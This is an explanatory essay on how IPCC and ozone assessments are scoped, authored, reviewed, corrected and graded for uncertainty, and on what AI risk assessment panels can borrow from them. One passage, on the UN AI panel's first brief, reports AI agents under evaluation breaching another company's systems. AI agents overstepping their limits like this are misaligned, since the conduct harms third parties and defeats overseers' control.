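# How negotiated scientific consensus documents are drafted, and what AI risk assessments can borrow

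## What negotiated scientific assessments are and who writes them

International scientific assessments are reports in which researchers judge what the existing evidence shows on a matter of public policy, so that governments can debate what to do without first arguing about the facts. In a negotiated assessment, governments also agree to the wording of the main findings. The best-known examples come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements* lists this as the first finding in its 2021 summary of the physical science: "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land."

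Many people had a say in that sentence. The full report had 234 authors from 66 countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and all 195 IPCC member governments had the right to contest the summary. A May 2021 draft of *Summary for Policymakers*, by Arias, Allan and colleagues, called human warming of the climate system "an established fact". When about 300 delegates met online that July to go through the text line by line, the authors' version said only that human influence "has warmed the climate system". The negotiation made this claim both firmer and narrower. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021) records that Luxembourg, with France, the UK, Jamaica and others, wanted stronger wording, while Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed Luxembourg's proposal. The authors offered "unequivocal". Saudi Arabia objected to a later version containing "unequivocally",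 and accepted the sentence only after delegates had replaced "climate system" with the atmosphere, ocean and land, where the human influence is beyond dispute.

An assessment is a structured expert judgement of what existing research shows, written for decision-makers and containing no new research. The IPCC's authors, for example, read published work and decide together how far to rely on it; the IPCC does not run experiments or monitor climate data. A literature review also starts from published work, but a few researchers usually write it on their own initiative for their colleagues, and they can leave a dispute open because nobody is waiting to act on the answer. Decision-makers commission an assessment, so its authors must give them a conclusion, even if it is that the evidence is thin.

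Assessments are harder to distinguish from the advice of expert committees. A committee typically serves one decision-making body, addresses a narrower question, and may recommend a course of action. For example, the Scientific Committee of the International Whaling Commission estimates the size of whale stocks for the commission, which regulates whaling. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* (Andresen, Baral and colleagues, 2018) puts that committee and the IPCC in the same category, which is reasonable because both provide science to governments. The IPCC differs mainly in that it covers more literature and refuses to make recommendations.

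A company's report on the risks of its own AI model differs from a negotiated assessment because the company's staff write it, largely from their own tests, and the company decides how much outsiders may read. The report may be honest, and it may contain evidence that nobody else has, but an assessment panel would treat it as one source among many, and one from an interested party.

### The main bodies

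The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Its members are governments, and any country in the UN or the WMO can take part. Scientists write the reports as volunteers, but governments decide which reports to commission, agree their outlines and elect the Bureau, the group of climate experts that steers each five-to-seven-year assessment cycle. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers the impacts of climate change and adaptation to them, and Working Group III covers ways to cut emissions. The IPCC has completed six full assessments since 1990.

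The seventh assessment is under way, but the US government, which has supplied around 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, stopped attending plenary meetings in 2025. In January 2026 President Trump ordered a withdrawal. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* explains that there is no formal way to leave, so a country can only stop taking part. Despite the order, 55 authors at US institutions are working on the assessment. On 4 December 2026 the members agreed a budget for 2027 but again put off a decision on when the reports will appear, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

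The Montreal Protocol is the 1987 treaty under which governments phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. US scientists drew attention to the problem in 1974, and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 sped up the negotiations. Three standing panels now assess the evidence for the treaty's members. The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the ozone layer and atmospheric chemistry, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel on how extra ultraviolet radiation affects people, ecosystems and materials, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel on substitutes for the banned chemicals and their cost. The authors settle their own texts, without line-by-line approval by governments. Andresen and colleagues call the ozone treaties a rare success in environmental politics but are wary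 of crediting the design of the scientific bodies. They say that design matters but is "seldom decisive", and that scientific advice has most influence where political conflict is mild to begin with.

Two international bodies now do comparable work on artificial intelligence. The older one produces the International AI Safety Report, which a UK-led group of 28 countries and the European Union launched in 2023 as the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The project came out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Its writers control the text. In the interim version, they set out their disagreements, including over what AI systems could already do and how likely the most extreme risks were. Computer Weekly headlined its coverage *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*.

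The newer body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. The Secretary-General recommends the members and the General Assembly appoints them. The panel is to write one report a year, and shorter thematic briefs as needed, on the opportunities and risks of non-military AI.

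The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report*, which covers seven domains including the economy, security and human rights, on 1 July 2026. Its first brief followed on 21 September. The panel announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the brief was about an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Governments help choose the panel's members but do not approve the text. The panel alone is responsible for the content of its report, which it describes as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse on every point.

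### The layers of an IPCC report

People who cite "the IPCC report" may mean any of several documents. The 2021 volume on physical science ran to about 1,300 pages, most of them in chapters, each with its own executive summary. The authors write a Technical Summary mainly from those executive summaries, then condense the material again into the Summary for Policymakers (SPM), which was 39 pages long in 2021. An IPCC scholar writing for Aberystwyth University calls the SPM "the only bit most people read". References in curly brackets link it to the chapters. In the May 2021 draft, the finding on human influence had references to eighteen chapter sections and two boxes.

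Each working group produces a volume of this kind. The IPCC then draws together the volumes and any special reports on single topics in a Synthesis Report, which consists of a longer report and its own SPM.

The IPCC uses a different word for each way governments consent to these layers. The definitions below follow its procedures (IPCC, 2013).

| Part of the report | Form of consent | What governments do |
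|---|---|---|
| Summaries for Policymakers | Approval | Discuss and agree the text line by line |
| Longer part of the Synthesis Report | Adoption | Discuss and agree the text section by section |
| Chapters and Technical Summary | Acceptance | Agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing each line |

Even close observers mix these words up. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes the full panel as "adopting" a working group's SPM, but under the procedures the panel "accepts" it. The panel cannot change an SPM once a working group has approved it.

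Governments approve the summary before they accept the chapters, and the authors may then change the chapters to keep them consistent with it. The IPCC allows only the changes that consistency requires and lists them in writing. It also relies on the authors, who take part in the approval session, to make sure that any new wording in the summary agrees with the underlying report.

A government that approves an SPM has agreed to its text but may still reject what follows from it. After the IPCC approved its 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States stated for the meeting's record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a move to "welcome" the report at the UN climate talks.

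### Relevant to policy without prescribing it

The IPCC describes its summaries as "policy-relevant but policy-neutral", and the General Assembly asked the UN's AI panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Authors may tell governments what a goal would require, or what is likely to follow from a choice, but not which goal to choose. A typical finding, from the IPCC's 2021 summary, is that holding warming at any particular level requires the world to cut its carbon dioxide emissions to at least net zero. This is highly relevant to a government deciding on a target, but it leaves open what the target should be and who should make the cuts.

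The IPCC did not begin with such a firm rule. In its first cycle, from 1988 to 1990, Working Group III was a place for debating policy alternatives. Participants from richer countries far outnumbered those from developing countries, several of which did not want climate policy worked out in such a setting. In 1990 governments created a separate committee to negotiate the climate treaty, and the IPCC came to see itself more strictly as a scientific body. Martin Mahony tells this history in a chapter in *Part IV* of the collection introduced by De Pryck and Hulme (2022).

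Mahony's main argument is that nobody can permanently fix the line between relevance and prescription, and his best evidence is the "burning embers" diagram, which first appeared in the 2001 assessment. The diagram uses blurred bands of colour to show its authors' estimates of when various harms set in as temperature rises. They wanted to help governments judge for themselves what level of warming counts as dangerous. A reviewer for the US government thought that even implying there was enough evidence for such a judgement came too close to prescription, while other reviewers found the chart far too cautious about when the danger begins. When the next assessment was in draft, a US reviewer called the chapter's approach close to "theological", and a German reviewer wanted it to engage more with 2°C as a possible target. These opposing complaints about the same pages suggest that the reviewers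 did not agree on what neutrality meant.

Some critics go further and argue that an assessment prescribes policy even when its writers take care not to. The emission pathways in the IPCC's fifth assessment, completed in 2014, relied heavily on burning plant matter for energy and storing the carbon underground, a technology unproven at scale. The assessment made no recommendations, but the technology has since appeared increasingly in national policy plans, and the critics think its place in authoritative scenarios helped put it there. The timing fits their view, though governments short of options might have turned to the same technology without the IPCC.

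### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Scholars commonly judge assessments by three qualities, following work by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues in the early 2000s. An assessment has credibility if experts in the field find its evidence and reasoning sound. It has relevance (often called "salience") if it answers questions that decision-makers face, in time for them to use the answer. Relevance is at issue in the dispute over the IPCC's current timetable, where governments disagree over whether all three working group reports must be ready for a UN review of climate progress that ends in 2028. An assessment has legitimacy if the people and governments concerned regard the process as fair to them. The IPCC has many members, but its legitimacy is weaker than that suggests because developing countries remain badly underrepresented among those who take part.

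Raising one of the three does not always raise the others. Some scholars would bring companies and members of the public into assessments to make them more legitimate. Andresen and colleagues reply that an international process with hundreds or thousands of scientists is already hard to run, and that other interests can make their case later, by lobbying. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a "fragile equilibrium". He writes that governments need assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed.

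De Pryck and Hulme regard government approval of the IPCC's summaries as one of the main reasons for the IPCC's high standing among policymakers, but approval can also keep information out of the summaries. In 2014, when governments met to approve the summary on cutting emissions, they fought over a graph that showed emissions for countries grouped by income, and over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had worked. Several governments wanted both left out because they bore directly on the talks that led to the Paris Agreement the following year. The graph was removed, and some authors complained that they had ended up with a summary *by* policymakers. Negotiators who wanted to see how emissions divided between richer and poorer countries had to look in the longer report.

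## How questions are set, authors chosen and drafts reviewed

The governments that fought over the emissions graph in 2014 had already commissioned that report, agreed its outline, proposed many of its authors and commented on a draft. These early steps get less attention than the final negotiation, but they determine who writes the report and what it covers.

### Setting the outline

An IPCC report begins with a scoping meeting, where scientists, other experts and government officials draft an outline. Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate participants, and the Bureau members of the relevant working group choose from the nominees. The member governments then decide in plenary whether to commission the report, and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget. In March 2009, for example, more than 100 experts from 51 countries met in Oslo to advise on a possible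 special report on extreme weather and disasters. Governments commissioned it the following month.

An outline consists of chapter titles with a few bullet points under each. It contains no findings, but delegates still argue over its vocabulary. *Governmental Approval*, which draws on De Pryck's eight years of watching IPCC plenaries, reports that delegates consider how different audiences could interpret a term and whether it relates to policy documents outside the IPCC. Some oil-producing countries have opposed the words "fossil fuel" to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change. Some delegates have also opposed "nationally determined contributions", the official name for countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement, because of unresolved disputes in the UN climate talks. Other governments try to get a subject into the outline in the hope of moving those talks forward.

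Governments also ask for things that the literature cannot supply. *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of the IPCC's procedures by the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, gives the example of the costs of adapting to climate change, on which little peer-reviewed work then existed. The review committee also worried that governments fix the outline so early that new research may have no obvious place in the report. It wanted authors to be able to adjust the outline without waiting for the next plenary.

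Governments can dispute the schedule as much as the wording. They chose to start the seventh assessment without agreeing when it would end, and the October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable, according to Carbon Brief. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four remaining options, under which the last of the three working group reports would come out between September 2028 and July 2029. Some countries want the reports to inform a UN review, but the technical phase of that review ends in June 2028, and under all four options only the physical science report would be out by then. Other countries say that fitting the schedule to the review would politicise the science.

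### Choosing the authors

Each government has a focal point, an official who handles its IPCC business and nominates authors. Observer organisations also nominate people. According to the IPCC (2025), nominations for the seventh assessment were open from 7 March to 17 April 2025, and the selection followed in August. The Bureau members of each working group choose mainly from the nominations but may add people whose publications they know, so a government cannot be sure of excluding a scientist by not nominating them.

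Coordinating lead authors are responsible for a whole chapter. They make sure that its parts fit together and are finished on time, and that questions spanning several chapters are covered. Lead authors write the sections, which mostly means combining other people's findings and revising the text after each review. They can ask contributing authors for a passage, a graph or some data, and can edit or merge that material as they like. Review editors, who do not write the chapter, check how the authors deal with comments.

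The IPCC's sixth assessment involved 782 authors, 66,000 peer-reviewed articles and almost 200,000 review comments (Kenny and Geese, 2025, *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas*). That is about 84 articles and 250 comments per author, though the load was slightly lighter in practice because many more contributing authors helped the selected authors. The finished assessment was around 8,000 pages long (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025, *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*).

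Under IPCC procedures, an author team should reflect the range of scientific views and expertise, include both newcomers and people who have done the job before, and have a balance of men and women. It should have at least one member from a developing country, and normally two or more. These are aims, and the Bureau members must report to governments on how far they met them.

Balance is hard to achieve when the nominations are unbalanced. Scientists from developing countries told the InterAcademy Council that some focal points overlooked the best volunteers, either because they did not know them or because they put political considerations first. Seeking regional balance can also leave out experts. In the 2007 report on impacts, five of the seven regional chapters had no more than one contributing author from outside the region, although some of the leading experts on a region live elsewhere.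 Under the current rules, the IPCC should make every effort to find authors from the region, and add outsiders when they have something essential to contribute.

The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders or authors until 2011. Critics had questioned the then chair's advisory and board roles at energy companies, as well as the practice of authors assessing their own research. The InterAcademy Council's committee did not investigate the chair's roles, but it recommended a strict policy, and the IPCC adopted one. The policy covers Bureau members, coordinating lead authors, lead authors, review editors and professional support staff, who must declare their interests on a form. A conflict is an interest, typically financial or professional, that could seriously impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. Strong opinions do not count as conflicts. Authors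 still assess their own papers, which is hard to avoid because the IPCC looks for leading researchers, who have often written a good part of the literature.

### Drafts and comments

Authors first show early text to a small number of colleagues, often the authors of other chapters. Formal review then has three stages.

| Text under review | Who comments | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First draft of the chapters | Experts (governments receive a copy for information) | Normally eight weeks, at least six |
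| Second draft of the chapters, with a first draft of the SPM | Experts and governments | At least eight weeks |
| Final draft of the SPM | Governments, in writing, before the approval session | At least eight weeks |

Each government must combine its ministries' views into a single set of comments, while experts comment individually and send far more comments overall. On the 2007 report on impacts, experts sent 22,205 comments on the first draft and 10,826 on the second, and governments sent 4,047, about 11% of the total.

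The authors reply to the comments in writing. The drafts are confidential until the report is final, when the IPCC publishes them with the comments and replies. The IPCC's *SROCC Second Order Draft Government and Expert Review Comments* (2019) contains the exchanges over a special report on the oceans and frozen regions, and those on the first chapter alone fill 175 pages. A reviewer from Saudi Arabia wanted more on how scientists trace local and regional changes to their causes. The authors called this a good point but rejected it for lack of space. Japan's government asked, among other things, for a topic to feature in the chapter's executive summary. The authors marked the comment "Accepted" and said they had added cross-references in the chapter, so reviewers do not always get everything they ask for when a comment is accepted. In the IPCC's *Second Order Draft Review Comments and Responses*,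 from the sixth assessment, one reviewer asked for coverage of COVID-19, and the authors replied that a different chapter now had a box on it.

Each chapter normally has two to four review editors. They help find reviewers, attend the meetings where authors go through the comments, and advise on controversial points. They must ensure that every substantive comment is properly considered, and they report in writing to the governments at the end. They may not write any of the text or review a chapter they helped write. They also cannot overrule the lead authors, who remain responsible for what the chapter says. A review editor who thinks the authors have dismissed a serious objection too readily can press them on it and include it in the written report. If a significant scientific disagreement remains, the review editor must ensure that an annex describes it.

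Review editors are also less independent than their role suggests. The working group's leaders run the writing of the report and choose the review editors, and one of the leaders normally serves as a review editor for each chapter.

### What authors may cite

Each report has a cut-off date for literature, because reviewers would not see how authors had used papers added after the review. The 2021 summary on physical science covered papers accepted for publication by 31 January that year, six months before governments met to approve it. Authors may cite a paper in their drafts while a journal is still considering it, provided that reviewers can get a copy. The cut-off makes reports less current, so when the Synthesis Report came out in March 2023, the assessment of physical science it drew on was already two years old.

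The IPCC gives priority to peer-reviewed work but has never limited itself to it. The 2001 assessment had 14,000 references. Journal articles made up 84% of those on physical science, 59% of those on impacts and only 36% of those on cutting emissions. Much of what is known about energy use or farming appears in government statistics, company reports and studies by bodies such as the World Bank. Excluding these sources would have left large gaps in the volumes on impacts and cutting emissions.

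The rules instead make the authors responsible for checking the quality of each source. If a document is not publicly available, they must send a copy to the support staff so that reviewers can request it. Blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications are not acceptable, and newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources for scientific information. The IPCC added most of these exclusions after an embarrassing mistake about glaciers.

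### The Himalayan glacier error

According to a short passage in the Asia chapter of the 2007 report on impacts, the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" was very high if warming continued at the current rate. The next sentence projected that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year.

Yale Climate Connections (2010) pointed out that a careful reader could have spotted the error without looking up any sources, because the passage said the glaciers would disappear but also gave them a remaining area of 100,000 square kilometres. That was about three times the area the Himalayan glaciers actually covered, which was about 33,000 square kilometres. The date was also physically implausible. According to MIT Technology Review's *Climate change authority admits mistake* (2010), the glaciologist Georg Kaser said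 that the Himalayas would have to warm by 18°C, and stay that warm, for the highest glaciers to melt.

The authors cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist*. Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate a year on* reports that Graham Cogley, a glaciologist at Trent University in Canada and one of the first to raise the alarm, believed someone had misread a 1996 UNESCO report, which gave the year as 2350. The area figures fit his explanation, because the UNESCO report gives the same two numbers for all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions. Yale Climate Connections wrote that the passage read as if someone had pasted together sentences from different sources.

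The chapter had been through the full review and had drawn 1,553 comments. The InterAcademy Council later went through the ones that concerned the glacier section. Six experts had read the section in the first draft, and none of them criticised it. It received twelve expert comments on the second draft, two of which bore on the error:

- David Saltz, an ecologist in Israel, noticed the contradiction. "100,000? You just said it will disappear," he wrote. The authors' note reads "Missed to clarify this one".
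- Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted that the claim held for the large glaciers of the Karakoram, in the west, and named papers that suggested otherwise. The authors noted that they had been unable to get hold of the papers and would consider them for the final version. They did not change the passage.

A member of the IPCC's own support staff complained twice about how few references this part of the chapter had, and the authors replied that they had added more. India's government also objected, calling the claim "a very drastic conclusion" that needed a reference or should go. Its comment was on the draft summary, where the authors responded by cutting the text on each region to a few lines, but the date stayed in the chapter. That India commented on the summary probably explains why Scientific American counts at least three reviewers who challenged the claim, India's government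 among them, while The Hindu says that neither of the two relevant comments on the second draft came from India.

Saltz had found two numbers that could not both be right, and Fowler had found a region where the 2035 claim might not apply, but none of these people wrote that the date was wrong. The authors would have found the mistake if they had followed up either comment, but neither required them to. The large number of comments on the chapter was also a poor guide to how closely anyone had read a particular page.

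The sentence stood for more than two years. In January 2010, after the Sunday Times reported where the claim came from, the IPCC said it would investigate, and an expert said he had warned of the mistake (Hood, 2010, *In new row, UN climate body to probe Himalayan glacier forecast*). The IPCC's official statement came more than a month after the error became widely known, and did not say whether there had been an error. Its leaders blamed a vacancy in the communications post and poor contact with the disbanded teams behind the 2007 report. The timing was bad because someone had recently leaked emails between climate scientists at the University of East Anglia and elsewhere, and critics were already accusing researchers of misrepresenting data.

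None of the IPCC's main conclusions depended on the glacier date. A year later, Carbon Brief wrote that the date was still the only substantial error anyone had found in the 938-page volume after rigorous checking.

### The 2010 review and what changed

In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council for an independent review of the IPCC. The Council appointed twelve experts, led by Harold Shapiro, a former president of Princeton University. They had about four months and took evidence from more than 400 people. The committee judged that the assessment process had been successful overall and was soundly structured. The rules already required authors to consider comments carefully and review editors to make sure they did, and the committee blamed both groups for failing to do so in the glacier case.

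The committee nevertheless proposed many new rules. The table compares some of its recommendations with what the IPCC did.

| Recommendation in 2010 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Clear criteria for choosing people for scoping meetings | Adopted |
| Formal criteria for choosing authors | Adopted, as aims |
| Guidance on which sources are unacceptable | Adopted |
| Visible labels on sources without peer review | Not adopted; all sources now go into one reference list |
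| A conflict-of-interest policy | Adopted in 2011 |
| Review editors pick out the most important comments, and authors answer those in detail | Not in the rules |
| An executive committee that includes three independent members | Partly adopted; the committee has no outside members |

The IPCC no longer requires authors to mark which sources in the reference list were not peer-reviewed. Its old rules did, though the committee found few cases in which authors had done so. Dropping the requirement makes it harder for readers to see when a claim rests on, for example, a campaign group's report.

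The proposal about important comments was meant to keep authors from being overwhelmed. The 2007 assessment had drawn 90,000 comments, and the committee thought that authors could not answer so many thoughtfully. The sixth assessment drew more than twice as many. The committee also noted that the review would not be truly independent while the people in charge of a report chose its review editors. It suggested that a small separate group or an outside scientific body choose them instead, but was unsure who had the standing and capacity to do so. The working groups still choose their own review editors. Anonymous review was on the agenda when the IPCC (2011) met in Kampala to decide on reforms, but the comments it has published since then still carry the reviewers' names. Such changes are slow partly because governments must agree on them by consensus, as Buck and colleagues point out about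 any rules on the use of AI.

The IPCC adopted its error protocol in May 2011 in response to the previous year's confusion. Anyone can report a suspected error to the secretariat. The current leaders of the relevant working group then handle it, even if their predecessors produced the report, so claims no longer get lost when a team disbands. They can close the case if they agree it needs no action. Otherwise, they consult the chapter's coordinating lead authors.

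If those authors accept the error, they draft a correction, with help from outside experts if necessary. If they deny it, a small group reviews the passage. If the dispute continues, it goes to at least three experts who were not involved in the chapter. Most of these steps have a two-month limit. When the leaders and the authors agree that something is wrong but cannot agree on a correction, the IPCC posts a "contested erratum" explaining the problem and leaves it for a later assessment.

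The protocol covers only factual errors that the authors could have avoided with the information available at the time. It would clearly have covered the glacier date. Nobody can use it to add newer research or reopen a judgement they dislike.

It is less clear that the reforms would keep a similar claim out. Authors today could not normally cite the *New Scientist* article, but they could still cite the WWF report that repeated it, because the rules allow reports by organisations if authors have checked them. Keeping the claim out would again depend on the authors checking the report properly, or on a review editor noticing that they had not.

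### How much governments decide in advance

Some scholars think the focus on the final negotiation overlooks earlier stages. *Politics of approval* traces the struggle back to the election of the Bureau and the approval of the outline, and counts author nominations and government review as further ways to influence the text. Governments evidently think these steps matter. According to Aberystwyth University, leaked diplomatic cables revealed that the US had manoeuvred to get its candidate elected co-chair of a working group for the 2013 and 2014 reports. Each working group has two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, but up to 2010 only developed countries had paid for the support staff who organise the writing and review. The InterAcademy Council found that the co-chair whose country paid generally had a particularly strong voice.

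De Pryck observes, however, that the outline leaves authors considerable freedom in how they treat each topic, and that they work autonomously once governments have approved it. The published comments support this, at least for the chapters. Authors turn down requests from both governments and experts, and must give a reason. The glacier case is an awkward example of this autonomy, because India's objection was correct but did not change the chapter.

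The argument from autonomy is weaker for the summary. Authors learn from government comments on the drafts which statements are likely to cause trouble at the approval session. De Pryck says this can lead to self-censorship, although authors sometimes keep a statement and fight for it. Self-censorship leaves little trace, because nobody has to explain in writing why a sentence was left out. The same is true when delegates keep a topic out of the outline. Authors may still write about it under another heading, but no chapter team has been asked to.

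Governments therefore seem to have more control over the questions than over the answers. For example, scientists had mostly been working with a warming target of 2°C, and governments pushed them to study a lower one by commissioning the 2018 special report on 1.5°C. The finished report gave the lower target new legitimacy, which was more than some of those governments had wanted.

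## How uncertainty is graded in words and numbers

Governments have a large say in an assessment's questions, but its authors must decide how sure they are of the answers and how to express that. In 2007 the glacier passage described the likelihood of its 2035 date as "very high". That term was not on the IPCC's list of probability words, and the passage did not explain how the authors had arrived at it.

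That list was part of the IPCC's calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary in which each uncertainty word has a defined meaning. Jessica O'Reilly traces its history in the collection introduced by De Pryck and Hulme. Only Working Group I, on physical science, used such language in the first assessment, and Working Group II, on impacts, began using it in the second. Both had common guidance for the 2001 assessment, but each chapter team adapted it to its own literature. The guidance for the 2007 assessment covered all three working groups but in effect let each choose its own approach. In its 2010 review, the InterAcademy Council recommended that all three describe how much evidence there was and how far experts agreed about it, as Working Group III, on cutting emissions, was already doing.

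### The 2010 guidance note

Later that year, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out a four-page method for all three working groups in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. They first warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it, and that people tend to stay too close to earlier estimates. As one remedy, they suggest that each author write down a personal judgement of the uncertainty before the team discusses it.

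The team then rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type (such as observations, theory, models or expert judgement), amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good quality are consistent, so ten papers that analyse the same measurements count for less than ten independent ones. The team also rates agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings overlap somewhat, since contradictory studies weaken the evidence and tend to divide the experts.

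The authors use these ratings to assign a confidence level of very low, low, medium, high or very high. Better evidence and more agreement should go with higher confidence, but there is no formula, and two teams with the same pair of ratings may choose different levels. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report those ratings and assign no confidence level. They should keep "low" and "very low" confidence for findings on matters of major concern, and explain why they are presenting those findings.

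Confidence is a judgement about how well founded a finding is, and readers should not convert it into a probability. Authors who can justify a probability may express it with a likelihood term. The table includes three optional terms, "extremely likely", "more likely than not" and "extremely unlikely", which the IPCC carried over from the 2007 assessment.

| Likelihood term | Probability of the outcome |
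|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Extremely likely | At least 95% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Extremely unlikely | At most 5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

Most of the ranges are nested. Anything "very likely" is also "likely", so an author who writes "likely" commits only to a probability of at least about 66%. The boundaries are deliberately fuzzy, and authors should preferably give a more exact figure if they have one. They should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

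How far authors can go depends on what the evidence tells them about the quantity in question. Mastrandrea and colleagues distinguish six cases.

| What the authors can establish | What they report |
|---|---|
| Very little, because the quantity is ambiguous, poorly understood or hard to measure | Evidence and agreement only |
| Whether it is positive or negative, but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
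| Its order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| A range | Likelihood or probability if possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event or a range of outcomes | Likelihood |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, as a graph or a set of percentiles |

In the last two cases the authors' confidence should already be high or very high, so they need not state it. A reader who finds "very likely" with no confidence level can therefore assume the authors thought its basis was sound. Where the evidence is overwhelming, authors may drop the qualifiers and state a fact, as they did in 2021 when they called human influence on warming "unequivocal".

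The authors must support whatever rating they choose with a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and agreement behind the finding, so that readers don't have to rely mainly on the authors' word. The account should also mention any assumptions and how the authors reconciled different lines of evidence.

### An example: how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide

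Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled and then stayed there. In the 2021 report on physical science, the authors gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. They combined four lines of evidence:

- physical understanding of the processes that amplify or dampen warming, such as changes in clouds
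- temperatures measured since the 19th century
- climates of the distant past, both colder and warmer than today's
- "emergent constraints", which are relationships across many climate models between something scientists can observe today and the model's sensitivity.

The physical processes alone allow a rough calculation. Doubling carbon dioxide initially traps about 3.93 watts of extra energy per square metre of the Earth's surface. For each degree of warming, the planet sends roughly another 1.16 watts per square metre back to space, once the authors have allowed for clouds, water vapour, ice and so on. Warming stops when the extra outflow matches the extra energy trapped:

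3.93 ÷ 1.16 ≈ 3.4°C

The outflow figure is uncertain, however, with a very likely range of 0.51 to 1.81 watts. Dividing 3.93 by each end gives a sensitivity of about 2°C to nearly 8°C. The upper end is so high because a modest error in a small divisor changes the result a great deal.

The other lines of evidence narrowed the range. They rely on different data and have different weaknesses, so a sensitivity of 7°C would require several of them to be wrong in the same direction. The assessment did not count the sensitivities of the newest climate models, some of which were above 5°C, as a separate line of evidence.

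The authors had high confidence in the bottom of the very likely range but only medium confidence in the top. All four lines of evidence helped rule out a sensitivity below 1.5°C, but none could rule out one above 5°C. The likelihood term gives the probability that the true value lies between 2 and 5°C, and the confidence levels show that the lower limit has better support than the upper one.

A reader of the summary can trace this reasoning back to the evidence. References in curly brackets after the finding point to a section of the Technical Summary and to sections 7.4 and 7.5 of the full report. Section 7.4 covers the feedback processes. Section 7.5 discusses each line of evidence, then explains how the authors combined them, with a table that compares the separate estimates with the final one. Someone who doubts the 5°C limit can see which evidence it depends on and dispute that evidence.

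The previous assessment, published in 2013, gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C but no best estimate, because different kinds of study pointed to different values.

### What a probability commits authors to

Authors who give probabilities are also predicting how often they will be wrong. If thirty independent findings each have a 90% chance of being true, about three should prove false. There is a 4% chance that all thirty are true and an 88% chance that between one and five are false. One failed "very likely" finding therefore does not prove that the grading was bad. If the authors meant 90%, a long series without failures would be more suspicious, because it would suggest that they had been too cautious.

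The IPCC's terms make this harder to test than the arithmetic suggests. "Very likely" covers everything from 90 to 100%, so a well-graded set of thirty findings could produce three failures or none. The findings are also not independent, since many rest on the same climate models, and an error in those models could make a whole group of findings wrong. Confidence levels do not correspond to any particular failure rate.

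No study appears to have counted how many old IPCC findings at each rating level turned out to be right. Such a count would be difficult because many projections are for 2050 or 2100, and most depend on how much the world emits in the meantime. Old findings could be checked against a newer IPCC report, but that check would not be fully independent, since the two reports would share much of their evidence and sometimes some of their authors.

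Climate sensitivity allows a partial check. The likely range was 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2001, 2 to 4.5°C in 2007 and 1.5 to 4.5°C again in 2013. The 2021 likely range falls entirely within each of these, which suggests that the earlier authors were not overconfident. But this is only one quantity, and its true value is still unknown.

### How readers understand the words

Calibrated language works only if readers understand the words roughly as the authors intended. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues have tested this several times. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked people to read sentences from the 2007 assessment and put a number on each probability term. The answers differed significantly from the IPCC's definitions, even among participants who could consult those definitions.

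The participants in that experiment were students and other members of one university community, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). The researchers found the same pattern in a nationally representative sample of Americans in 2012. They then ran the study in 25 samples and 17 languages and obtained 10,792 valid responses, according to the project's summary on Grantome, a database of research grants.

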